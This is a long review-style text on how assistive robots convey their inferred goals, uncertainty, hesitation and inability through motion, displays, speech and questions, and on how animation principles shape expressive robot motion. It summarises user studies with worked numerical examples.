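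| | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the inferred target correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness (1–10) | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration (1–10) | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

Without legible motion, people did little better than guessing between the two targets. The moderate setting provided most of the benefit. The stronger setting made the motion seem more intuitive but did not improve the collaboration. Some participants found it too assertive, as expected from the angle between push and movement.

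The 96 and 99 percent may overstate how well people could read the robot's belief, because anyone who felt understood could name their own target. The two questions did produce identical percentages in both legible conditions. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the robot had inferred the wrong target at the pause. The results clearly show that legible motion made people feel understood, but they do not show whether people would have noticed if the robot had misunderstood them.

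The second study used a real robot arm and two boxes 8 centimeters apart. Fifteen people each made five reaches with ordinary help and five with legible help. With legible help, ratings rose from 5.08 to 8.25 for intuitiveness and from 5.28 to 8.17 for collaboration. Control effort fell by 27 percent, but the average reach took 12 percent longer (11.13 seconds instead of 9.91). The test statistic for duration implies that all 15 people were slower with legible help.

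In the first study, control effort meant the average strength of the joystick input at each moment. If the second study used the same measure, multiplying the averages by the durations shows that total input per reach fell by about 18 percent rather than 27 percent, because people steered for longer. That reduction would still be worthwhile for someone who finds the joystick tiring. The researchers did not stop the real arm to ask people about the inferred goal, because that might have been unsafe, so the evidence that people understood which goal it had inferred comes only from the on-screen study.

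Both studies used only two targets, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test confident wrong guesses. They warn that legible help could make such a guess harder to resist. Suppose the robot wrongly favors the cup and has a 0.61 share of control over the hand's movement, while the user exaggerates a push towards the tissue by 30 degrees. If the robot heads directly for the cup, the hand moves to the tissue's side. If the robot also exaggerates by 30 degrees, the hand moves to the cup's side until the user's pushes have lowered the robot's confidence. The robot's exaggeration would help the user see the error sooner but make it harder to correct. A test with deliberate wrong guesses could show which effect matters more.

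### Screens, speech, headsets and touch

A robot can also use a display to show which goal it has inferred. Liu and colleagues object that displays need extra hardware and divide the user's attention between steering and reading. But a display can show a wrong guess without moving the arm further towards the wrong goal.

*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) compared four types of feedback with the same shared-autonomy software. Two used a tablet, which marked either the inferred object with a box or every candidate with its probability. The other two used a voice, which either named the inferred object whenever it changed or read out the probability of every candidate above 40 percent. Twenty-five people used each version to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling on a cluttered table.

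All four versions increased the share of time that the robot's inferred goal was correct. The inference software was identical, so they could do this only by changing how people used the joystick. The inferred goal also changed less often. Belsare and colleagues call these changes in the robot's guess "corrective inputs", but they do not measure the user's effort. The four versions did not differ significantly on either measure, so adding probabilities brought no detectable benefit over naming the inferred goal.

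People's preferences depended on the task. For shelving, 52 percent preferred the screen with all the probabilities and 24 percent the single box. For sorting, 48 percent preferred the single box and 16 percent the probabilities. One participant said they had not looked at the numbers in the cluttered scene. Hardly anyone chose the spoken probabilities, although some liked the short spoken updates because they could keep watching the arm. Trust rose significantly only with the single box in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale.

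Brooks and Szafir found no clear benefit from showing the goal unless the display also showed the robot's planned path. Their 27 participants all wore augmented reality headsets, which overlay images on the real scene. One group saw nothing about the robot's plans, another saw a sphere around the inferred object, and a third saw the sphere and a series of virtual grippers along the planned path. Only the third group kept their hands off the controls for significantly more of the movement than the first, and only they found the robot more predictable.

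The two studies measured different things. Knowing the inferred goal is enough to correct a wrong guess, but a person deciding whether to let go may also want to know what the arm will do next. In Brooks and Szafir's study, the arm approached each object through several intermediate positions, and a sphere around the object would not explain a turn along the way. The sphere alone may also have had a benefit too small to detect with only nine people per group. Brooks and Szafir cite Zolotas and Demiris, who used a headset to show wheelchair users the information behind the chair's assistance and found that it improved their performance.

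All these displays except the voice are passive, meaning the user has to look at them. Sarter and Woods suggested signaling mode changes through sound or touch, since pilots' eyes are often busy. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) tests this idea with a robot that learns from its user. A headset showed what the robot had inferred, and a touch signal alerted the user when the robot needed more teaching. The signal appeared to reduce the time people spent monitoring the robot, leaving them freer to do other things. The combination worked better than either method alone. A case study in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) found that explicit feedback also helped people predict which chair leg a robot was trying to assemble. Participants found both an ordinary screen and a headset with touch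 signals more intuitive than the robot's motion alone, although that motion was not designed to be legible.

| Channel | What it can convey | Attention it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Legible motion | The inferred goal | Only watching the arm |
| One marked object on a screen | The inferred goal | Brief looks away from the arm |
| All candidates with probabilities | The inferred goal, its rivals and the robot's confidence | Reading, which is harder in a cluttered scene |
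| Speech | A change of goal, or the probabilities | Listening while steering, with no way to skip ahead |
| Augmented reality | The inferred goal and the planned path | Little looking away, but a headset to wear |
| Touch | That the robot needs input | A brief interruption, then none |

### Interpreting an informed user

A user who can see the robot's belief will use the joystick differently, and the robot should take this into account. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study with 25 participants and a study of a real arm with ten, in which people were shown the probabilities of the possible goals. When they could see these probabilities, people let go more readily in the online study and gave less input to the real arm. Hoegerman and colleagues also conclude that people intervene more when they can see that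 the robot is wrong, which is plausible, but the tests they report cover only the reduction in input.

In the older model of the user, every push has a cost for effort, whatever the robot believes. Hoegerman and colleagues multiply this cost by the probability that the robot displays for the user's goal. If the screen shows 90 percent for the tissue, someone who wants the tissue has little reason to push, but someone who wants the cup has good reason to. The robot should therefore interpret a push as a possible sign that it has inferred the wrong goal.

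Suppose the user now pushes one unit straight ahead, which brings the hand equally close to both objects. In the older model, the push gives no evidence about the goal, so the tissue's probability stays at 90 percent. In the new model, with a coefficient of 1, it falls to 80 percent. If the user lets go, the probabilities in the robot's formula don't change, but the robot gradually takes more control.

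Twelve people then tried the new method in three kitchen tasks, such as fetching a salt shaker. In every task, they gave fewer inputs than with the older method, and they rated the robot as better at predicting their goals and easier to control. The new method changed both how the robot interpreted a push and how it took over when the user let go, so the study does not show how much each contributed.

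## Expressing uncertainty, hesitation and inability

A robot that has settled on a goal can show it through motion or on a screen. But sometimes it has no clear best guess, or it knows the goal but may be unable to achieve it. Suppose the user asks the arm at the table to "pass me that." If the robot doesn't know whether "that" means the tissue or the cup, the user has to name the object. If it knows the user wants the tissue but is unsure how to grasp it because a box hides part of it, the user has to move the box. If the tissue is out of the robot's reach, the user has to fetch it. A signal that shows only that something is wrong leaves the user to work out which kind of help the robot needs.

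*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) draws similar distinctions in a benchmark that tests whether robot software declines instructions it should not carry out. If the user asks for a favorite snack, the robot should ask which one. If the user wants the warm cup, it should explain that its camera image does not show temperature. If the user wants a chair put inside a mug, it should say that this is impossible. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) also separates inability from uncertainty. When a robot lacks a skill, all the actions it is considering may fail, so asking the user to choose between them is pointless.

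### Hesitation when two hands reach for one object

People often hesitate when they reach for the same thing at the same moment. In *Did you see it hesitate?*, Moon, Parker and colleagues (2011) recorded people's arm movements in reach-and-retract tasks, some with hesitation and some without, and replayed them on a six-jointed robot arm. They showed recordings of the human and robot movements to 86 people, who recognized the hesitations on the robot too.

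Moon (2012), in *What should a robot do?*, derived the Acceleration-based Hesitation Profile from these human movements, as a specification that software can apply to a new reach. In an ordinary reach, the hand accelerates forward and then brakes to a stop at the object. In a hesitation that ends in retreat, the braking comes early and continues after the hand has stopped, so the hand moves back. A second forward acceleration then ends the retreat. An industrial robot avoiding a collision would instead brake hard and stay where it stopped.

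People recognized the profile as hesitation both when they watched the robot and when they worked with it. But compared with abrupt stops, it did not significantly affect team performance or people's opinion of the robot. Moon's 2017 thesis, *Negotiating with robots*, describes a later system that generates hesitations in real time, so that the person and the robot can respond to each other's movements. In experiments with this system, conflicts ended faster and the shared task went significantly better. A recognizable hesitation may not help the team much unless the robot also reacts to what the person does next.

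In these experiments, the person could tell why the robot hesitated because both were reaching for the same object. A robot can also use motion to ask which goal the person prefers, if the scene makes the choices obvious. The robot in *Timely Negotiation and Correction of Shared Intentions With Body Motion* (2019) can hand an object to either of a person's hands, and it can hesitate between them or switch partway. The person answers by extending or withdrawing a hand. If both hands are extended, the robot treats either as acceptable and should choose quickly.

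### Degrees of uncertainty in motion

*Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes uncertainty on two scales. Commitment is how far the robot moves towards its goal or withdraws from it. Vigilance is how much of its motion goes into checking its surroundings. A confident robot has high commitment and low vigilance, and a curious one is high on both. Hesitance lies near the middle of both scales, and fear combines withdrawal with high vigilance. The model places these states on a continuum of increasing uncertainty that ends in inactivity. The researchers could not test inactivity because a motionless robot gives observers no expression to distinguish.

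To turn the scales into motion, they split the hand's velocity v into two parts. With ĝ as the direction from the hand to the goal, the rate of progress is

ρ = v · ĝ.

One part of the hand's velocity carries it towards or away from the object, and the other carries it sideways, which changes the angle from which it faces the object. If the hand moves at 10 centimeters per second, at 60 degrees to the line towards a tissue, it approaches at 5 centimeters per second and moves sideways at 8.7. These two parts produce four building blocks: approach, pause, retreat, and a "probe" that circles the object at a fixed distance. A fifth, the "twitch", moves the joints while the hand stays in place. Eleven measurable descriptors, such as the number of pauses and the length of a retreat, specify the details of the movement.

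In an online study, 55 people watched four animated reaches together and chose a label for each from six options, including "none" and "other".

| Intended state | Motion | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | One pause, quick approach | 47 |
| Curious | Two pauses, sideways looks of 20 degrees | 29 |
| Hesitant | Five pauses, three slow retreats of 5 cm | 34 |
| Fearful | Four pauses, one abrupt retreat, a shiver | 38 |

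People most often chose the intended label for each motion, but 13 labeled the curious motion hesitant and 14 labeled the hesitant one fearful. Bector and colleagues acknowledge that people could have matched some labels by elimination.

Participants then compared pairs of movements that differed in one descriptor, and in 13 of 20 pairs they clearly chose one as the stronger expression. For example, 54 people judged a reach with five retreats more hesitant than a reach with one, and only one disagreed. But slower approaches and more frequent retreats made the robot look both more hesitant and more fearful, so using them to strengthen the fearful motion may make it harder to distinguish from the hesitant one. The study also did not test whether participants could tell what the robot was unsure about. Someone who recognizes hesitation may still not know whether to name an object or move the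 box.

For *Dance2Hesitate*, Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026) recorded hesitant movements by dancers, who are trained to control how they move. Eleven dancers guided a robot arm by hand towards a tower of wooden blocks with slight, significant or extreme hesitancy. The start and target stayed the same, so the differences between recordings come from how the dancers moved. The researchers logged the arm's joint angles, speeds and forces in 66 movements. They also filmed 14 dancers with depth cameras, recording 84 arm movements at the same three levels and 70 whole-body movements at the extreme level.

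The dataset could help train a robot with an adjustable level of hesitancy, but no observers judged the movements. The labels therefore record what the dancers meant to express, which people watching may not see. The dancers could watch one another for about ten minutes beforehand, which may have made their styles more alike. The robot recordings contain no confident reach for comparison. The researchers caution that the meaning of a pause depends on the setting, so a model trained on this one task may not transfer to the tissue and the cup.

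### Showing what the robot cannot do

If a cup is too heavy to lift, the robot's hand stops at the cup, and a person may not realize that the robot was trying to lift it. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, let the rest of the arm show what the hand would have done. Let x_f be the position where the hand gets stuck and x_d the position it was meant to reach. For each body point b (the elbow, shoulder and base), let Δ_b be its displacement during the attempt. The planner finds the movement ξ that minimizes

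Σ_b d(Δ_b, x_d − x_f) + (1/λ) Σ_t ‖ξ_{t+1} − ξ_t‖²,

while keeping the hand at x_f and avoiding collisions. The first sum rewards body points for moving as the hand should have moved. The second keeps the motion smooth, and a larger λ gives smoothness less weight. The function d compares a body point's displacement Δ with the hand's intended displacement u:

d(Δ, u) = −‖Δ‖ ‖u‖ (cos θ)^k,

where θ is the angle between them. Lower values are better, so the formula favors large movements in the right direction, and a larger k makes direction matter more.

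Suppose the elbow could either rise 10 centimeters straight up or move 15 centimeters at 45 degrees to the vertical. Lower values are better, and the factor ‖u‖ is left out because it is the same for both movements. With k = 1, the slanted movement is better (−10.6, compared with −10 for the straight one). With k = 3, the value used in the user studies, the straight movement is better (−10, compared with −5.3 for the slanted one). The robot therefore lifts its elbow while its hand stays on the cup.

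Kwon and colleagues got confusing results when they copied how each joint or body point would move in a successful lift or push. When the planner copied the joint angles, the elbow went down during the failed lift. When it copied the movement of each body point, the robot swung to the left instead of appearing to push.

The researchers first refined the robot's attempt in two preliminary studies with 60 people each, who found it clearest when the robot made the attempt quickly, returned at a moderate speed and did this three times. In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the robot use the new method, while the others saw it repeatedly back away and return to the point of failure, as robots in earlier work had done.

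With the new method, 95 percent of people picked the correct goal from four options, compared with 60 percent for repeated failures. The improvement was largest for pushing a shelf, because a hand resting on a shelf gives little hint of the goal. For the cup, the reach alone made the goal fairly clear. People also ranked the true cause of the failure higher among five possible causes, with its average rank improving from 3.02 to 1.98. Another of the five, that the robot was too weak, was also a reasonable answer. After seeing both versions, people were more willing to help and work with the robot making expressive attempts.

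The planner took about half a second if the robot's base stayed still and a few seconds if it moved, so a robot could plan an attempt soon after detecting a failure. However, the method works only when something stops the hand from reaching its destination. It cannot show that the gripper is the wrong shape or that the camera cannot see the tissue. A robot can state the cause of such failures in speech. The robot in *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (2023) used four levels of explanation. The simplest was a head shake, and the others were spoken. The fullest named the action that failed, why it failed and the last action that succeeded.

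### When a question is worth the interruption

A question costs the person some attention, so the robot should ask only if it expects the answer to save more than that. Let q be the probability that its best guess is wrong, L the loss if it acts on a wrong guess, and c the cost of the question. If the person always answers correctly, the robot should ask when

qL > c.

If fetching the wrong object wastes 20 seconds and asking a question takes 4, the robot should ask whenever its probability of error exceeds 20 percent. When it is 70 percent sure that the user wants the tissue, acting at once has an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6 seconds, so it should ask. At 90 percent, the expected loss is 2 seconds, so it should act. If the cup held hot tea and a mistake were as bad as losing 300 seconds, the threshold would fall to 1.3 percent.

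Wrong answers make questions less useful. If the robot mishears or the user misspeaks one time in ten, the expected loss from errors is still 2 seconds after asking. Adding the 4 seconds spent asking brings the total to 6 seconds, the same as acting immediately with 70 percent confidence. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) therefore considers both how easy a question is to answer and how much the robot would learn from the answer.

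### Requests that a bystander can follow

Someone busy with other work may not know what a robot is doing or why it has stopped. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) describes robots that assemble furniture and ask for specific help when something goes wrong. The robots compare the expected state with what a motion-capture system detects. If a robot should be holding a table leg but isn't, the software works out what a person could do to fix the problem and searches for words to request that action.

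To choose the words, the software uses a model of how a listener would interpret them. If Λ is a possible request and a* the action the robot needs, the score is

P(a* | Λ) = fit(Λ, a*) / Σ_a fit(Λ, a),

where "fit" measures how well the words match an action and the sum covers every action the listener might think of. With two white legs in the room, "Give me the white leg" fits both equally well and scores 0.5. If the robot adds "that is on the black table" and the fit is 0.8 for the right leg and 0.1 for the other, the score rises to 0.89. As with legible motion, what counts is the fit relative to the alternatives. A simpler version that scored only the fit to the intended action preferred the shorter, ambiguous request.

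In an online test, people read a request and chose which of five videos showed the requested action. They were right 21 percent of the time with "Help me", which is about chance, 47 percent with fixed templates such as "Hand me part 2", and 64 percent with requests generated using the listener model. With requests written by the researchers, they were right 94 percent of the time. Many people confused a leg "near" the table with one "under" it.

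Tellex and colleagues then had 16 people work on their own assembly task and help the robots only when asked. With specific requests, 78 percent of interventions were error-free, compared with 57 percent when the robots said only "Please help me" (p = 0.039). People also seemed to respond faster to specific requests, but the difference was not significant. The number of requests they eventually fulfilled did not differ significantly either, probably because they had a minute to try several things. The robots also needed help that they could not ask for, and the experimenters had to step in 34 times to prevent damage or end software loops.

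### Calibrated questions from language-driven robots

A robot that plans with a language model can use the model's probabilities to decide when to ask, but those probabilities may be wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, addressed this with KnowNo, a method based on conformal prediction. This statistical technique uses past cases to decide how many options to keep so that the correct one is usually among them. KnowNo works as follows:

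1. The language model proposes four possible next actions, and the software adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

The threshold comes from about 400 labeled practice cases. For each one, the software computes one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The basic version then takes the 341st smallest result for a target success rate of 85 percent. If that value is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. It asks when the tissue is at 0.7 and the cup at 0.25, because it keeps both, but acts when they are at 0.9 and 0.08, because it keeps only the tissue.

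Ren and colleagues prove that the robot will reach the target success rate on average, even if the model's probabilities are poor. The proof assumes that new cases resemble the practice cases, that the person answers correctly, and that the robot can perceive the scene and carry out the chosen action. On a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87 percent of the time but completed the task only 76 percent of the time, because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. Without any help, the robot completed 51 percent of tasks. KnowNo asked for help in 67 percent of cases, compared with 81 percent for a simpler method with the same planning success.

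The target rate also gives every mistake equal weight. A robot calibrated to be right 85 percent of the time does not distinguish between bringing the wrong snack and spilling hot tea, whereas the rule qL > c does.

Later tests suggest KnowNo transfers poorly to harder instructions. *AmbiK* (2025) roughly reproduced KnowNo's results on its original kitchen data, where it succeeded in 79 percent of cases and asked questions in 85 percent. On AmbiK's own ambiguous kitchen tasks, KnowNo's options often failed to cover what the user wanted. With GPT-3.5, the coverage score was 0.28 for unambiguous tasks and 0.06 for those that depended on the user's preferences. All the models in that comparison are now old.

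Newer models do not necessarily ask for clarification more often. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined how often models did so when a partner told them to place a piece. With text descriptions, GPT-5 asked in 23.8 percent of turns, the newer GPT-5.5 in 8.8 percent and the older GPT-4.1 in 1.6 percent. All three were more likely to make no move when their own beliefs were more spread out, which is at least an appropriate response to uncertainty.

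*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) extends calibration to robots that turn camera images directly into movement. It sets the threshold for calling an expert by running whole tasks and checking whether they succeed. The threshold therefore accounts for execution failures, which KnowNo's guarantee leaves out, and for small early errors that make later steps harder. But the robot still has to notice its trouble in time. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) points out that a robot cannot ask for help if it does not recognize its own failure.

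### Motion or words

| Signal | Speed | Precision | Burden on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant motion | Immediate, but slows the task | Shows doubt, rarely its cause | Watching the robot |
| Expressive failed attempt | A short pause to plan, then three repetitions | Shows the task and a physical obstacle | Watching the robot |
| Question | One exchange | Can name the options | Listening and answering |
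| Request for help | As long as the help takes | Can name the object and action | Stopping other work |

Motion works well when the user is already watching and can see the choices. In the earlier example, the robot is 70 percent sure the user wants the tissue. If a legible detour adds 0.7 seconds and lets the user stop a wrong reach after 5 seconds instead of 20, the expected delay is 0.7 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 seconds, which is less than the 4 seconds a question takes. If the user is looking elsewhere, the detour saves no time and the question is better. A robot can also combine the two by pausing between the objects and asking which one the user wants.

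Speech can also be misread. In an experiment listed by the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, 63 people watched a humanoid robot answer another person's requests. They were more likely to remember its answers as refusals if it had hesitated while speaking. A second group of 59, who only listened to the conversations, showed the same bias. A robot that is willing to help but unsure how should therefore say so plainly.

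### When expressed confidence is wrong

Both the robot and the person make worse decisions if the robot's confidence doesn't match its success rate. Suppose the robot assigns 90 percent confidence to the tissue but is right only 60 percent of the time at that confidence level. It calculates an expected loss of 2 seconds from acting, so it doesn't ask a question that would take 4 seconds, although the real expected loss is 8. An underconfident robot that reports 70 percent but is right 95 percent of the time asks the 4-second question to avoid an expected loss of 1 second. The person may also learn to ignore its expressions of uncertainty, including the justified ones. Under shared autonomy, the same errors would give the robot too much or too little control.

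Conformal calibration protects against some of this, but it makes the robot ask more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which favored certain answer letters regardless of content, KnowNo still reached its target but asked for help in 86 percent of cases. A robot can also meet its target on average while doing poorly on one kind of case. If a fifth of the cases are about personal preferences, a robot that is right in 45 percent of those and 95 percent of the easy ones meets an 85 percent target. The user would have much less reason to trust it with a snack than with the tissue.

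Calibrating motion is harder because a pause has no agreed numerical meaning. Even words such as "likely" correspond only imperfectly to probabilities, according to earlier work that Bector and colleagues summarize. Their model does not yet calculate how hesitant a robot should look from how uncertain it is, and the three levels in the dancers' recordings are not tied to failure rates. Researchers could calibrate the motion by showing people reaches at each level, asking how often they expect the robot to succeed, and comparing their answers with how often it does.

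## Animation principles and expressive motion

Film animators conveyed hesitation, effort and intention through movement long before roboticists tried to. In 1981 Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston of Disney published a set of animation principles, which John Lasseter of Pixar applied to computer animation in 1987. Takayama and colleagues saw a use for these principles in robots, because a robot computing its next movement looks the same as an idle one. Even robotics researchers sometimes confuse the two, and some have narrowly avoided being hit by an arm that suddenly started to move.

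Anticipation prepares the viewer for an action, as when a robot looks over a door handle before reaching for it. Follow-through carries an action to a believable end. Shimon, a robot that plays the marimba, makes the preparation and follow-through of its strokes visible, which helps human musicians keep time with it. Timing can change the meaning of a movement, so a robot looks pleased if it rolls away briskly but disappointed if it leaves slowly. A reaction shows whether the action worked, as when a robot raises its torso slightly after a success and lowers it after a failure. Exaggeration makes the main part of a movement more extreme. The humanoid robot Simon, for example, acted out a fable with enlarged gestures.

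### Forethought and reaction

For the 2011 study by Takayama and colleagues, a Pixar animator produced videos of the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. Its tasks were to open a door, deliver a drink, usher a person into a room and ask for help with plugging itself in. The 273 participants watched online. Some saw the robot show forethought before each action, while others saw only the functional movement. Some also saw it react to the result. Everyone saw two successes and two failures.

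| Average rating (1–7) | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought: how sure people were of their interpretation | 5.20 | 5.69 |
| Forethought: appeal | 4.27 | 4.83 |
| Forethought: approachability | 4.54 | 5.05 |
| Reaction: competence and intelligence | 3.86 | 4.72 |

Forethought made people surer of what the robot was trying to do, but it did not make them more accurate (p = 0.37). The researchers counted a description as correct if it contained a keyword such as "open" or "deliver". They found that 84 percent of descriptions were correct for the door and only 29 percent for the ushering, so the task mattered far more than the forethought. The researchers suggest that the staging made the answer obvious, since the scene contained only a robot, a person and a door. A scene with a tissue and a cup on a table would be a better test. Until someone runs it, designers should be wary of a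 cue that increases confidence but not accuracy, because a user who is sure of a wrong interpretation has less reason to keep watching.

Reacting to the result raised the robot's perceived competence and intelligence by about as much as succeeding did. This finding is less secure than the one about sureness. The tests have more than 1,000 degrees of freedom, which matches the number of ratings, not people. If each person had given the same rating four times, the effect on sureness would still be significant at the usual threshold, but the effect of reacting would miss the stricter threshold that the researchers set for the competence and intelligence ratings.

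### Showing the telling pose sooner

Animators cannot prepare every movement a robot will make, so *Anticipation in Robot Motion*, by Gielniak and Thomaz, automates one form of anticipation. Many gestures contain a pose that carries their meaning, such as the raised palm in "stop". The algorithm groups the frames of a recorded gesture by the direction the palm faces and treats the largest group as that pose. It then looks for the shortest route from the first frame to the pose and skips the frames in between.

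The researchers tested this on Simon in three experiments. In the first, 224 people tried to name 13 gestures from still images. For 12 of them, people did best with the pose the algorithm picked. In the second, 82 people stopped a video as soon as they could name the gesture. Among correct answers, they stopped 697 milliseconds sooner on average with the anticipatory versions. In the third, 210 people saw clips of different lengths. The anticipatory versions were easier to recognize only in clips that ended between 40 and 100 percent of the way to the telling pose. Shorter clips showed too little of the gesture for people to recognize either version, and longer clips showed enough for them to recognize both.

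None of the experiments included the original gesture played faster, which would also make the pose appear earlier. The method also suits gestures better than assistance. Reaching was the only gesture where the algorithm missed the best frame, and no more than 25 percent of answers were correct for any still image of it. A hand stretched towards a table might be picking something up or putting it down, and the palm's direction doesn't show which object the hand is heading for.

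### Exaggeration and attention

Gielniak and Thomaz (2012) automated exaggeration in *Enhancing Interaction Through Exaggerated Motion Synthesis*. Their software splits a movement's motor torques into patterns and measures how much each one varies. It then amplifies the patterns that drive the movement and shrinks the rest. In the simplest case, it raises each pattern's variance to a power α. With α at 1.5, a variance of 4 increases to 8, and a variance of 0.25 decreases to 0.125. The motors' torque limits set the maximum for α.

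Simon then acted out an Aesop fable about grapes while a synthetic voice narrated it. Some people saw only exaggerated movements, some saw only ordinary ones and others saw an equal mix. In the first experiment, 54 people filled in missing words from the story. Averaged over six questions, they were right 82 percent of the time for words that had accompanied an exaggerated movement and 53 percent for the others. The paper gives no significance test for this difference. Across this and a second experiment with 68 people, those who saw only exaggerated movements rated the robot as more engaging (5.24 versus 3.53 out of 7) but less realistic (2.87 versus 4.21) than those who saw only ordinary ones.

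In the second experiment, the researchers also tracked participants' eyes and found that participants looked longer at the body parts that moved more strongly. Participants then adjusted the exaggeration of a virtual Simon, where 0 was roughly the original movement and 1 was the limit of its motors. On average, they chose 0.15 as the most robot-like setting, 0.43 as the most human-like and 0.89 as the most cartoon-like. They liked 0.73 best.

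This exaggeration differs from a legibility planner's because the software amplifies whatever shape the movement already has. If the arm's usual reach for the tissue curves towards the cup, amplifying that curve could take the hand even closer to the cup, making the movement more striking but less legible.

### Laban's effort qualities

Dance and acting teachers describe the manner of a movement using four "efforts", terms that come from the choreographer Rudolf Laban. Space is direct or indirect, Weight is strong or light, Time is sudden or sustained, and Flow is bound (tightly controlled) or free. These terms apply to any moving body, including a robot without a face or human proportions.

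To use the efforts in software, researchers have to turn them into measurements. *Emotion Recognition in Contemporary Dance Performances Using Laban Movement Analysis* (2025) computes Weight as

Weight = Σ ½ α_j v_j²,

where v_j is the speed of joint j and α_j is its importance. Doubling every speed makes Weight four times as large. It also makes the movement look more urgent, which belongs to Time, so a robot can't always change one effort and leave the others alone.

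Knight and Simmons (2015), in *Layering laban effort features on robot task motions*, added Laban efforts to movements a robot was already making for a task, using the same joints for both. In *Laban head-motions convey robot state* (2016), they applied the four efforts to the heads of two small robots, one of which could move its head in only two ways. Across 1,028 ratings of 72 videos, people recognized all four efforts significantly well. Other researchers have used efforts to design the flight paths of small drones, and Bector and colleagues report that observers could perceive emotional qualities in the flight alone.

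The Space effort is the most likely to interfere with legibility. Knight, Thielstrom and Simmons used direct and indirect paths to express a robot's attitude towards its destination in *Expressive path shape (swagger)* (2016). A legible detour around the cup is also an indirect path, so the user might take it as reluctance to fetch the tissue. Speed and rhythm are safer ways to express an attitude while the path shows the goal.

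### Expression by hand and by optimization

An animator needs no cost function or observer model and can convey anything that viewers will recognize, including thought or disappointment. But each task takes skill and time to animate, and the result may not fit a new scene. Ribeiro and Paiva's *The practice of animation in robotics* describes robot animation as an extension of film animation in which the movement has to adapt to the people the robot meets. The animator also has to stay within the limits of the hardware. In the videos of the PR2, the torso exceeded the speed limits of the real lift.

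An optimizer can handle new scenes, and it may produce an animator's technique that nobody programmed, as the legibility planner did with exaggeration. However, its motion conveys only what its score measures. A legibility score covers goals and has no term for mood, and adding one requires collecting people's judgments. Bangalore Raghu and colleagues describe a method that learns to rate any trajectory on valence (how pleasant it seems), arousal and dominance. A planner can then minimize the distance from a desired emotion, so one learned model covers the whole range of emotions.

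With either approach, a movement can lose some of its expression when the robot executes it. *Beyond Kinematic Tracking* (2026) addresses this in humanoids by giving the controller separate targets for the dynamics and posture that make a movement expressive.

User studies have generally found animation techniques beneficial. *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018) reviewed 27 articles and concluded that the techniques help people understand a robot's intentions and state. The review also called for long-term tests, which matter for assistance because people may enjoy a flourish at first but become annoyed when the robot repeats it at every meal.

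### Expression generated by language models

Language models have absorbed a great deal of writing about how people and cartoon characters move, so they can take over some of the animator's decisions. Hielscher, Scaparro and Arras (2026), in *Context-Aware Generation and Modulation of Expressive Motion Behavior using Multimodal Foundation Models*, built a system that receives a description of the situation in text, sound or images. The original version works in four steps:

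1. The model picks a sequence from a library of recorded gestures.
2. It describes in words how the robot should perform each gesture, much as a director would.
3. It rates each gesture on six animation principles, including anticipation, timing and exaggeration.
4. The software converts the ratings into settings for the particular robot.

The settings work because the library stores each gesture as a dynamic movement primitive, an equation that generates the movement of a joint:

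τ²ÿ = α(β(g − y) − τẏ) + f(x).

Here y is the joint's angle, ẏ its velocity and ÿ its acceleration, g is the angle it should end at, and α and β are constants. The first part pulls the joint towards g like a damped spring. The term f(x) adds the gesture's shape, and x tracks how far the gesture has progressed. Increasing τ slows the gesture down. Multiplying f by 1.5 widens a wave from 20 degrees on each side to 30, while the arm still ends in the same place. To add anticipation, the software briefly reverses the acceleration at the start, so the arm draws back first. To add follow-through, it makes one joint's movement depend on another's, as if the other joint were dragging it along.

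In a video study, thirty people rated how well the behavior of Pepper, a humanoid robot with a mobile base, fitted three written situations, such as meeting an old acquaintance. They rated the adjusted gestures above the same system's unadjusted gestures, and rated both above behavior from an earlier method in which a language model writes code from the robot's basic commands (p < 0.001 for the difference between adjusted and unadjusted gestures and between unadjusted gestures and the earlier method). Hielscher and colleagues also trained a smaller model to do everything in one step, which cut the average response time from 12.9 to 2.4 seconds without making the results worse. The system also generated greetings for a four-legged robot and an industrial arm. A delay of 2.4 seconds is acceptable before a greeting but too long for an arm that responds to a joystick.

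In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Salim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 wrote commands for the Pepper robot's individual joints to accompany 50 spoken phrases, without a library of gestures. Fifty new people rated the gestures in each of five rounds, and the researchers used the ratings and comments to improve the next round. The final gestures scored significantly higher than the first for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity, but the gains were modest. The largest increase in expressiveness was 0.32 on a five-point scale, and only about half of the final ratings were above 3.

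The feedback also made the gestures less varied. After people criticized the arm movements, the model largely stopped using the arms. Without the earlier feedback in its prompt, the fine-tuned model kept reusing four or five gestures for everything. Lee and colleagues suggest giving the model larger building blocks than single joints, and the library used by Hielscher and colleagues is one way to do that.

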